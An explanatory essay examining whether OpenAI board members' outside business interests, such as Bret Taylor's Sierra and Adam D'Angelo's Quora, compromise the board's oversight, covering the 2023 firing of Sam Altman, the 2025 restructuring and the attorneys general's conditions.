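# Do OpenAI board members' outside business interests compromise the board's independent oversight?

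## OpenAI's two boards and what counts as a conflict of interest

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a for-profit business controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. Its directors appoint the directors of the business, and they mostly appoint themselves. Nine of the eleven people on the foundation's board also sit and vote on the company's board. Several of the nine run or partly own other businesses that buy from OpenAI, sell to it or build on its products. Do those outside interests compromise the board's oversight?

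Critics say outside interests do compromise the board's oversight, because directors whose own companies gain or lose from OpenAI's decisions cannot judge those decisions impartially. OpenAI's defenders reply that experienced directors nearly always have outside interests, and that they need only disclose them and recuse themselves from the votes affected. Others think the larger problem is that the board is too weak, or too closely tied to the company's fortunes, to oversee it regardless of who the directors are.

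### How one board became two

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money to pay for research on a much larger scale. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A single board, the nonprofit's, governed both.

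OpenAI restructured on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and its subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC (the company, from here on). PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The restructuring also removed the profit caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that all shareholders, including Microsoft and the foundation, now hold regular shares that gain value in proportion to the company's value. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

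The foundation owns only 26% of the company but controls it through special voting rights that no other shareholder has. It appoints every member of the company's board and, in OpenAI's words, "can replace directors at any time". Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, says that only the foundation can appoint company directors, but that its right to remove them is non-exclusive, so someone else can remove them too.

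### What a director owes to each

A director owes loyalty to the organization whose board he or she sits on. For a foundation director, that means loyalty to the mission, with no need to weigh it against anyone's profit, since a charity has no shareholders. A company director must balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit. OpenAI plays down this difference, pointing out that the two organizations have the same mission. It says it put the same people on both boards partly to avoid "fragmented governance".

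Still, the duties can conflict. Suppose the company wants to issue new shares equal to a tenth of its existing shares. A company director might accept a low price to win an investor who brings scarce computing power. A foundation director has to ask whether the charity, whose stake would shrink from 26% to about 23.6%, is getting enough in return. Someone who sits on both boards has to weigh both concerns and reach a single decision.

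The conflict is hardest to resolve when a model is ready to sell but may not be safe. The restructuring is meant to settle such cases in advance. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests in these decisions, and that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, has a duty only to the mission.

The foundation's finances complicate this, though. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the foundation's tax filing, obtained by the New York Times, which put its stake in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The foundation had begun that year with about $14 million on hand. Nearly all of its wealth therefore depends on one company, and a director who delays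 a product for the sake of the mission may also reduce the money available to fund that mission. Directors would face that pressure even if none of them had ever owned a business. It is a clash between duties rather than a conflict of interest, which requires a private stake.

### November 2023

The present board originated over a few days in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

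On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. In an announcement quoted by Fortune (2023), the board said it did so because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit within hours.

After the board fired Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. Microsoft, the largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Four days after his removal, Altman was chief executive again, Good Morning America (2024) recounted. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not immediately regain their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on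 what became a three-person board. The Information lists the two new members as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. OpenAI also let Microsoft send a non-voting observer to board meetings and promised an independent review.

Both Altman and D'Angelo, one of the directors who voted to remove him, faced questions about possible conflicts of interest from outside business. According to *Openai sam altman investigation board results*, a March 2024 news report, Altman had reportedly clashed with Toner over an academic paper critical of OpenAI's approach to safety, while others worried that his other investments posed conflicts of interest. The board's public statement mentioned only candour. But if the directors knew little about those investments, the complaints about candour and conflicts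 were nearly the same, because a board cannot oversee a stake it doesn't know about. D'Angelo's company, Quora, offered a rival to OpenAI's text products while also buying access to them (9to5Mac, 2024), and Altman publicly acknowledged that people had raised the matter.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review and reported in March 2024. It attributed the firing to "a breakdown in trust", according to a summary cited by Fortune (2024). It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. WilmerHale mostly criticized how the board had handled the firing, without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry, or a chance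 for Altman to respond. Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI announced governance changes, including a stronger conflict of interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### Who sits on the boards now

The membership below, as of December 2026, comes from OpenAI's list and the foundation's later announcements. The dates show when each person joined the nonprofit's board; the company's board has existed in its present form only since October 2025.

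| Foundation director | Joined | Role on the company's board | Work outside the boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Director | Chief executive of Quora |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Chair (of both boards) | Runs the AI startup Sierra |
| Sam Altman | Rejoined March 2024 | Director | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Director | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation |
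| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Director | Former president of Sony Entertainment |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Non-voting observer | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Director | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment fund; senior executive at BlackRock |
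| David Vélez | July 2026 | Director | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a digital bank |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Director | Chairman and chief executive of the financial services company BNY |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Non-voting observer | Adviser at a US government AI testing centre; founder of the Alignment Research Center |

The list leans more towards business than the 2023 board did. When Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman joined, The Information wrote that the board had shed its origins as "a quirky group of academics and techies". *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board* noted that Ogunlesi joined while OpenAI was considering a shift towards for-profit status. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* interpreted the appointment of Vélez and Vince as preparation for selling shares to the public. The OpenAI Foundation stressed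 their record of leading global institutions and their philanthropy.

Kolter and Christiano are the exceptions. OpenAI recruited Kolter in 2024 for expertise in AI safety, and Kolter now chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the same committee in an appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced on September 9. OpenAI had committed to having a second foundation director move to serving only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano, a newcomer, appears to fill that role, so no sitting director had to give up a vote at the company.

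Two other directors and one observer, Microsoft, have joined and left since the crisis. Summers resigned in November 2025 after a congressional committee released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Fortune (2025) reported. Fidji Simo joined in March 2024 while chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, and later became an OpenAI executive. Simo is no longer on OpenAI's list of directors, and gave up the executive role in July 2026 because of illness, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026). Microsoft gave up its observer's seat in 2024.

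Inside Philanthropy (2026), much like OpenAI, describes the foundation's main power as the right to appoint every company director and to replace any of them at any time. But because the two boards overlap, nine of the eleven people who hold this power would be using it on themselves or on a fellow director.

### Four terms and one invented contract

Suppose an organisation's director owns 10% of a supplier that bids for a $100 million contract with the organisation. The supplier expects a $20 million profit, so the director's share would be $2 million. A rival offers the same goods for $95 million. The organisation would save $5 million by choosing the rival, but the director would lose that $2 million.

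The director has a **conflict of interest**, meaning a private stake that could sway a decision he or she must make in the organisation's interest. The conflict exists as soon as the supplier bids, even if nobody has behaved badly and the bid is the cheapest.

The usual remedy is recusal, which means the director stays out of both the discussion and the vote. Arguing in the supplier's favour and then abstaining does not count. Even a proper recusal has limits, because the other directors know whose company it is and the director may have helped draw up the specification months earlier. Recusal can also deprive an organisation of expertise. In one real case, the conflict affects a director's government post rather than the OpenAI board. As an adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, Christiano will step aside there from everything related to OpenAI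 and from all model evaluations, which takes one of the centre's specialists off a good part of its work.

The director counts as independent if the board's test covers only drawing a salary from the organisation or owning shares in it, but probably not if the test also covers large contracts with a director's other businesses. OpenAI's structure page calls every director it lists except Altman independent without giving a test, so readers can learn very little about directors' outside business from the label alone.

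**Self-dealing** is the narrowest and most serious of the four terms. It means that the contract went ahead without the approvals the law requires. Broadly, the director must disclose the stake, and colleagues who have none must approve the deal as fair to the organisation. The director's company can then lawfully win the contract. A director can therefore have a conflict of interest without self-dealing, though people who argue about OpenAI sometimes treat the two as the same.

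### Whether it exists, how the board handled it, what it changed

Much of the dispute mixes up three questions that need different evidence: whether a conflict exists, whether the board handled it properly, and whether it changed a decision. Ownership records and customer announcements, many of them public, will often establish that a conflict exists. Judging how a board handled it requires meeting minutes, written disclosures and the conflict policy, which boards seldom publish. Judging whether it changed a decision requires knowing what the board would have done otherwise. The rival's $95 million bid offers a comparison in the invented case, but there is no rival bid when a board decides whether to release a model or keep a chief executive.

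Whether a director has a conflict, whether it was handled properly, and whether it changed the board's decision are separate questions. A director might hide a stake in a supplier and vote for it, yet the supplier might have won anyway because it was the cheapest. Or the director might disclose the stake and leave the room, and friendly colleagues might still pick the supplier's more expensive bid. In D'Angelo's case in 2023, Quora openly did business with OpenAI and competed with it. Whether this affected D'Angelo's vote is much harder to say, and WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust in Altman and Brockman. Proof that a director has a stake, or that they left the room, is not enough to establish whether the stake changed the board's decision.

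## The directors' business ties: the critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Much of the case against the directors comes from *The OpenAI Files*, a website that two nonprofit watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published on June 18, 2025. According to Field, in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI and a month working on the report. The site has more than 50 pages and draws on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and news stories. As Nolan noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025), news outlets had already reported much of the material.

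The Tech Oversight Project's press release for the launch, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), accuses board members of having "significant potential conflicts of interest" while overseeing the restructuring. "Potential" is accurate because public records can show that a director's company buys from OpenAI, but not how the board handled that relationship. Johnston called the work an archival project and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

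The press release was harsher on Altman. In it, the Tech Oversight Project's director, Sacha Haworth, accused him of self-dealing, a charge that public sources alone could hardly prove. The release did not accuse the other directors of self-dealing.

OpenAI declined to comment to Field. A month before the launch, its lawyers had told California's attorney general that the company's loudest critics, especially Elon Musk, were spreading a false story for commercial gain. The two watchdog groups say they took no money or help from Musk or any other competitor. Field reports in *Nonprofits That Lobbied to Regulate OpenAI Face Legal Subpoenas* that The Midas Project and Johnston later received subpoenas, apparently as part of OpenAI's court fight with Musk. The groups' funding matters less than it would if they relied on anonymous testimony, because readers can check the public sources themselves.

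Parts of the critics' case are out of date. The restructuring is complete, Larry Summers has left the board, and David Vélez and Robin Vince joined it a year after the site went up. Not For Private Gain's more recent *Update* (2026) counts six of the foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Paul Christiano's arrival makes that six of eleven. All six also vote on the company's board, which has only nine members, so the proportion there is higher. One of the six is Altman, whose holdings are a separate matter. For the longer-serving directors' ties, Not For Private Gain refers readers to *The OpenAI Files*, so the two lists should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

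### The complaint to the tax authority

In July 2025 the Midas Project also filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. A charity can lose its tax exemption for private inurement, which means letting its earnings go to insiders.

OpenAI's lawyers had already answered a similar charge that May, after a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general. Their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) argues that a charity may control a business that makes money for its employees and investors, and gives the example of the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company behind Firefox. This is a reasonable answer about employees and investors, but it does not address the concern here, that a director's other company might get favorable terms from OpenAI.

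The IRS has not announced an outcome, but we can infer very little from this because US law generally forbids the agency to disclose whether it is examining a particular taxpayer.

### Bret Taylor and Sierra

Taylor, who chairs both boards, has the outside business closest to OpenAI's own. He runs Sierra, which he co-founded with former Google executive Clay Bavor. Sierra sells companies AI agents that deal with their customers. It launched in February 2024, less than three months after Taylor joined OpenAI's board, with $110 million from venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Benchmark.

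Taylor defended himself to Robison in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself* (2024). He said Sierra was a customer of OpenAI and of several other suppliers. He did not see Sierra and OpenAI as direct competitors, because Sierra made a product for businesses and was not trying to build artificial general intelligence. He also said that his work at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations, and that he could recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap".

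The claim that OpenAI and Sierra work at different levels looks weaker now. The Next Web reported that when Vélez and Vince joined the board in July 2026, Taylor said their experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses". The more OpenAI sells directly to businesses, the closer it comes to Sierra's market.

Recusal would work well enough if the board had to approve a contract with Sierra. It is harder to apply when the board discusses whether OpenAI should build its own customer-service agents, or how much it should favor its own products over those of companies that build on its models. These strategic questions can come up in many meetings, often without anyone mentioning Sierra. A chair also usually helps decide what the board discusses, so stepping aside is more complicated for a chair than for an ordinary director.

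OpenAI has not always mentioned the tie when describing Taylor as independent. The lawyers' letter of May 2025 lists him among the independent directors as a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, former chair of Twitter's board and former technology chief of Facebook. It leaves out Sierra, the company he was running at the time. The omission made the list a poor guide to his interests, though I would not call it concealment, since Taylor had discussed Sierra with the press 15 months earlier.

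### Adam D'Angelo, Quora and Poe

D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a service where people can use chatbots from several AI companies. Not For Private Gain calls Poe a major OpenAI customer. Poe also competes with ChatGPT, because someone who uses OpenAI's models through Poe may not need a ChatGPT subscription.

If the board discussed keeping a new model exclusive to ChatGPT for six months, D'Angelo would have a stake in the decision even if no contract with Quora were involved. Exclusivity might win OpenAI subscribers, but Quora's Poe would have to do without the model.

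It is less clear how this stake would influence him. D'Angelo has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI's management because he is a customer, but he might also prefer a weaker OpenAI because he is a competitor. In 2023 he voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, which is evidence against the idea that the tie simply makes him deferential, though it doesn't prove that the vote was disinterested.

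OpenAI counts D'Angelo as independent, and the lawyers' letter lists Quora next to his name. He joined the board in 2018, years before Poe existed, so a check made only at his appointment would have missed the conflict.

The board does not seem to have ruled out new members with ties to competitors. After the 2023 crisis, D'Angelo called Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of the data and AI company Databricks, to ask whether he might join the board. Palazzolo described Databricks as a quasi-rival of OpenAI in *The Nonprofit Versus For-Profit OpenAI Powder Keg*.

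D'Angelo also reportedly has a stake in Cerebras, a chip maker that has a contract with OpenAI. This allegation has much weaker support than the one about Poe. Not For Private Gain does not list the stake, though there was good reason to include it.

### Adebayo Ogunlesi, Global Infrastructure Partners and BlackRock

Ogunlesi's tie is to data centers, which house the chips OpenAI uses to train and run its models. His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, now belongs to the asset manager BlackRock, and according to OpenAI (2025), he also sits on BlackRock's board.

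Not For Private Gain identifies a tie between Ogunlesi and a $30 billion AI data-center fund in which his firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner. The fund is separate from Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project with SoftBank, Oracle and others. OpenAI announced Ogunlesi's appointment on January 14, 2025, a week before it and its partners unveiled Stargate, but the paper does not claim that either his firm or BlackRock has invested in that project.

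The fund still matters because it could one day rent space to OpenAI, or compete with it for sites and electricity. If OpenAI negotiated a lease with the fund, recusal would be fairly straightforward, because there would be a named counterparty and a price to approve. A decision to double OpenAI's spending on computing would be harder to classify, because it could raise the value of data centers generally, including ones that OpenAI never uses.

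BlackRock's other investments are a more remote concern. The firm holds shares in many large companies, some of which do business with OpenAI, but it holds them mostly on behalf of clients. If such holdings alone disqualified a director, few senior people in finance could serve.

OpenAI appointed Ogunlesi for the same experience that creates the potential conflict. Its announcement stressed his knowledge of corporate finance and infrastructure investment. A company that spends heavily on data centers needs a director who can judge financing deals.

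### David Vélez and Robin Vince

Vélez's Nubank has more than 135 million customers, and Vince's BNY is a custody bank, which holds and administers investments for others. The Next Web described the two banks as exactly the sort of customers OpenAI wants. Not For Private Gain points out that both are already customers and that OpenAI profiles them on its website. It says only that the relationships "may create conflicts of interest".

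I think these are the weakest of the five cases, mainly because the banks have so much other business. In an invented example, if OpenAI cut its prices by a fifth, a customer spending $10 million a year on its models would save $2 million. That would raise annual profit by 25% at a startup earning $8 million and by 0.05% at a bank earning $4 billion, so only the startup's chief executive would have much reason to care about the price cut.

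The actual contracts could matter more than this suggests. Vince has put data and AI at the center of his overhaul of BNY, so a delayed model or a change in OpenAI's terms could disrupt plans worth far more than what the bank pays OpenAI. The extent of the disruption would depend on how easily BNY could switch to another supplier. A customer profile is not enough to settle how much the contracts matter, but knowing how much the banks spend and what terms they receive would help.

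### The case for disclosure and recusal

OpenAI's general reply is that it has a system for managing these interests. It announced that the board had strengthened its conflict of interest policy after WilmerHale's review in March 2024 and had created additional committees.

The foundation's tax filing for 2024, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, describes how the policy works. Directors and officers must disclose any potential conflict, and every year they must confirm that they are complying with the policy and fill in a disclosure form. The board's audit committee, which according to the filing consists only of independent directors, oversees the process.

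This is a better system than leaving directors to judge their own conflicts of interest. The annual form should pick up interests that arise after a director joins, such as Poe. OpenAI's lawyers also gave one example of recusal, telling California's attorney general that Microsoft's former observer took no part in portions of board meetings that could create a conflict.

The argument from expertise is stronger still. In their letter, the lawyers praised the independent directors' "extraordinary breadth of experience". A director who buys AI for a large bank may notice when management's sales forecasts are unrealistic, and one who finances data centers may spot an overpriced lease. Without such people, the board would have to rely on the executives it is supposed to supervise. The events of 2023 give this argument some support. BusinessLIVE's *OpenAI board backs return of Sam Altman* (2024)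 reported WilmerHale's finding that the old board had not expected Altman's firing to destabilize the company. More experienced directors might have predicted this, although D'Angelo, who was already running a technology company, voted for the firing.

The argument shows that OpenAI needs directors with business experience, but not that they must be running its customers or suppliers while they serve. Nicole Seligman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann have both led large organizations, and neither appears on Not For Private Gain's list of directors with commercial ties. OpenAI could reply that AI changes so quickly that retired executives soon fall behind. That is plausible for a director assessing data-center deals, but less so for one checking whether the chief executive has disclosed his investments.

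Recusal also becomes more awkward as more directors are affected. If the board voted on the terms OpenAI offers business customers, Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince would all have reason to step aside. That would leave five of the nine directors, including Altman. The vote could probably go ahead, but with fewer outsiders to question him.

Such terms may never reach the board, because managers normally set them. Recusal therefore wouldn't stop executives from giving a director's company a discount or early access to a model, which could give the director a reason to be lenient with them on unrelated matters. Not For Private Gain does not allege that this has happened at OpenAI. Ruling it out would require comparing the contracts of directors' companies with those of similar customers.

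The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware acknowledged worries about conflicts of interest and board independence when they approved OpenAI's restructuring. They attached oversight conditions to the approval.

### Reid Hoffman's different choice

One earlier director dealt with the problem by leaving. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, gave up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2023. He wanted to avoid the perception of a conflict with other AI startups he was involved with, Robison wrote. (Hoffman's board seats also feature in a later antitrust claim, which is a separate dispute.)

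The comparison is uncomfortable for Taylor because Hoffman left over how his involvement with other AI companies might look, and Taylor stayed while running one. When a director leaves, no one has to decide at each meeting which subjects overlap with his other business, and the board avoids suspicion about discussions that never come to a vote.

Hoffman's resignation does not mean Taylor was obliged to resign too. A director may resign out of caution when disclosure and recusal would have been enough, and resignations can leave a board with fewer outside directors. By that November, half of OpenAI's remaining directors were its own employees. Whether Taylor should have resigned depends largely on how often Sierra's interests come up, and OpenAI has not published a record of his recusals.

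### What OpenAI publishes and what it keeps private

OpenAI has not published its conflict of interest policy. The board announced a stronger version in March 2024 but gave few details, BusinessLIVE reported. OpenAI does publish its Charter, which sets out the principles behind its mission, and its Preparedness Framework, which explains how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

From its founding, OpenAI stated in its tax filings that any member of the public could see its conflict of interest rules, governing documents and financial statements. When the magazine WIRED asked for them, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*. In the foundation's filing for 2024, the entry on public access reads "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

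That filing counts eight of the nine directors at the end of 2024 as independent, but the IRS test for independence covers less than it appears to. It mainly covers whether a director is paid as an employee or a substantial contractor, or is involved in certain reportable transactions with the organization. Reasonable directors' fees do not count against independence, so Taylor and D'Angelo could both pass even though the for-profit side of OpenAI paid them $140,000 each that year for an average of five hours' work a week.

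In the filing, OpenAI's nonprofit also answered "No" to a question about whether it had reportable business transactions with its directors or with companies they control. That question covers only the nonprofit, which mostly made grants in 2024. Quora and Sierra buy from the for-profit business, so their purchases could be large without changing the answer.

On May 8, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman requesting every current and past conflict of interest policy for OpenAI's directors and officers (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He also asked for records about the audit committee and a briefing on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts. He set a deadline of May 22. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had still not published the details of its policy.

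## Whether the board can oversee the company at all

Some critics worry less about the directors' business ties than about the board's ability to oversee the company. They argue that the board hears too little from management, has no staff of its own to find out more, and is barely separate from the company it supervises. Publishing OpenAI's conflict of interest policy would help outsiders judge the directors' business ties, but it would not tell the directors any more about the company. If retired judges replaced the five outside directors who have commercial ties, the judges would still rely on Altman's team for information and still sit on both boards.

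### Toner and McCauley's argument

Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, made the best-known case for this view in The Economist, in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024). They wrote that they were "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure when they joined the board, McCauley in 2018 and Toner in 2021, but came to believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

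They argued that if any AI company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, which had a nonprofit in charge, a written mission and a board whose job was to uphold that mission. Because they believed OpenAI had failed to do so, they wanted governments to start regulating AI companies. Their argument would apply even if no director owned a business that buys from OpenAI.

Part of the failure, in their account, was that the board lacked information. They wrote that Altman's long-standing behavior had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. On the TED AI Show podcast that same week, Toner said the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had lied to other directors while trying to push her off the board. She argued that Altman could explain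 away any one of these incidents, but not the pattern.

The examples are not equally strong. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months, and few people expected the response it got. Failing to tell the board was sloppy but not much evidence of deceit. The startup fund matters more here, because directors cannot ask a chief executive to recuse himself from discussions involving a stake they have never heard of. In press accounts of the third charge, Altman left one director with the false impression that another wanted Toner gone, which is milder than a lie. Toner and McCauley have not published the notes that the directors compared at the time.

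The board also failed because it could not enforce its decision to fire Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding his return, and many of them had money at stake. A former employee who signed it later told a journalist that OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, in which staff could sell their shares to investors, and that people "had millions of dollars on the line". OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in 2025 that there was "zero support" for the idea that employees had acted for the money. One anonymous account cannot establish what hundreds of people were thinking, but a sale that depended on the company surviving would have given them a strong reason to want the crisis over.

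The 2023 board also hurt its own cause by never clearly explaining its actions. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam thought the directors meant well but owed an explanation to everyone involved, not only the employees. It is hard to know how much profit contributed to the board's defeat and how much its silence did. A board that had prepared its case might still have lost, but there is no example of one in OpenAI's history.

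### The reply from Taylor and Summers

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in The Economist four days later, on behalf of the new board. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they rejected the claim that worries about AI safety had made Altman's removal necessary. They relied on WilmerHale's review, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. Toner and McCauley had both given evidence to the review. According to the passage Taylor and Summers quoted, the old board had not fired Altman over product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

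The reply is a good answer to the suggestion that the old board had discovered a dangerous product, but a much weaker answer to the complaint that Altman had misled the directors, because WilmerHale's list doesn't include statements to the board. The new directors' six months of good experience with Altman came after the events in dispute, when he had just got his job back and had good reason to be open with them.

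Still, WilmerHale saw far more evidence than any outsider has, and it concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Anyone who fully accepts Toner's account has to explain that conclusion. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, which makes the disagreement hard to settle. Business Insider noted that Toner and McCauley stood by their decision to remove him.

### What the attorneys general required

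The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose its 2025 restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which took effect the day before the restructuring closed, gives the fuller text of the conditions both sides agreed on. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments and explains that Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity.

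Most of the company's directors must be independent, which means at least five of the nine. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board decides which of its own members qualify. If it considered only employment, eight would qualify. If it also excluded everyone on Not For Private Gain's list of commercial ties, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone would qualify, two fewer than required. The independence requirement prevents OpenAI employees from holding half the seats, as they did in 2023, but it does little about directors who run OpenAI's customers.

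The company must set up three committees, one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance, all made up entirely of independent directors. That should keep Altman from voting on his own pay or picking the people who supervise him. But the committees use the board's own test of independence, so Taylor or Adam D'Angelo could sit on the one that examines conflicts. The memorandum also calls for "robust" conflict of interest policies without defining the word or requiring OpenAI to publish them. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation that the three committees exist or of who sits on them.

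The strongest condition applies to safety and security decisions, in which the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". "Any other interest" seems to include a director's outside business. If D'Angelo opposed delaying a model because Quora's chatbot service needed that model, he would break the rule, even if the delay would also have cost shareholders money.

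A selfish motive is hard to prove, because directors seldom admit to one and a vote against delay may look the same whether the reason is the mission or money. The rule also covers only safety and security, and OpenAI has not published how it decides what counts as either. Decisions about prices, exclusive products and data-center contracts probably fall outside the rule, and most of the directors' business interests would come up in those decisions.

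The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics published a year after the restructuring, adds that OpenAI has dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement. That may matter less than it appears to, because the memorandum keeps the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the rule about safety decisions applies however OpenAI words its mission elsewhere.

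The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, though its other members may serve on both boards. The chair may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and must receive everything its directors normally receive. This partly addresses the shortage of information that Toner described, but if managers left something out of what they send the board, the chair would be as uninformed as the directors.

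**Training.** Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties to each. It could help someone who has run a bank but never served a charity, but not a director who already understands both duties and finds that they conflict. The company's chief compliance officer teaches the course with outside lawyers, so directors learn how to stay independent of the company partly from one of its employees.

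Christiano now fills the second foundation-only seat, which the terms required within a year. California's text specifies a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, who would have had to give up a seat at the company. Delaware's summary requires only two such directors within the year, so a newcomer qualifies. Removing a sitting director from the company's board would have reduced the number of directors with loyalties to both the foundation and the company, while adding a newcomer does not.

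Two further terms affect whether the foundation can do its job. The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. OpenAI must also make the company's senior people available to California's attorney general every quarter, and some foundation directors twice a year. Those meetings come closest to what Toner and McCauley wanted because they let a public official ask the questions, but the public does not learn the questions or OpenAI's answers.

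### Overlap and staff

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board. If the other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, wanted to remove one of the company's directors, they would need six votes for a majority, including at least four from the nine who sit on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

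One argument for the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know its products and budget, and a wholly separate foundation board could easily end up knowing less. But Kolter, the committee's chair, has no vote at the company and is still entitled to the same papers as those who do. OpenAI could give other foundation directors the same access.

The shortage of staff is harder to defend. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although it has hired people to run its grant programs. In September 2026 it still had no chief executive. Its safety committee, made up of part-time directors, is supposed to check the work of a company training some of the world's most capable AI models. The foundation may have undisclosed help, and the agreement under which the company provides resources is not public. If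 it has none, the law is hardly the reason, because the foundation's board has the final word on what it reasonably needs.

Taylor chairs both boards, and his testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, suggests that he doesn't see this as a gap. When asked at the 2026 trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a reasonable answer about research, since a charity can supervise a laboratory without running one. But it leaves out the foundation's power to stop a release, which is the main thing the attorneys general preserved.

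### The safety committee's record

When the restructuring closed, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

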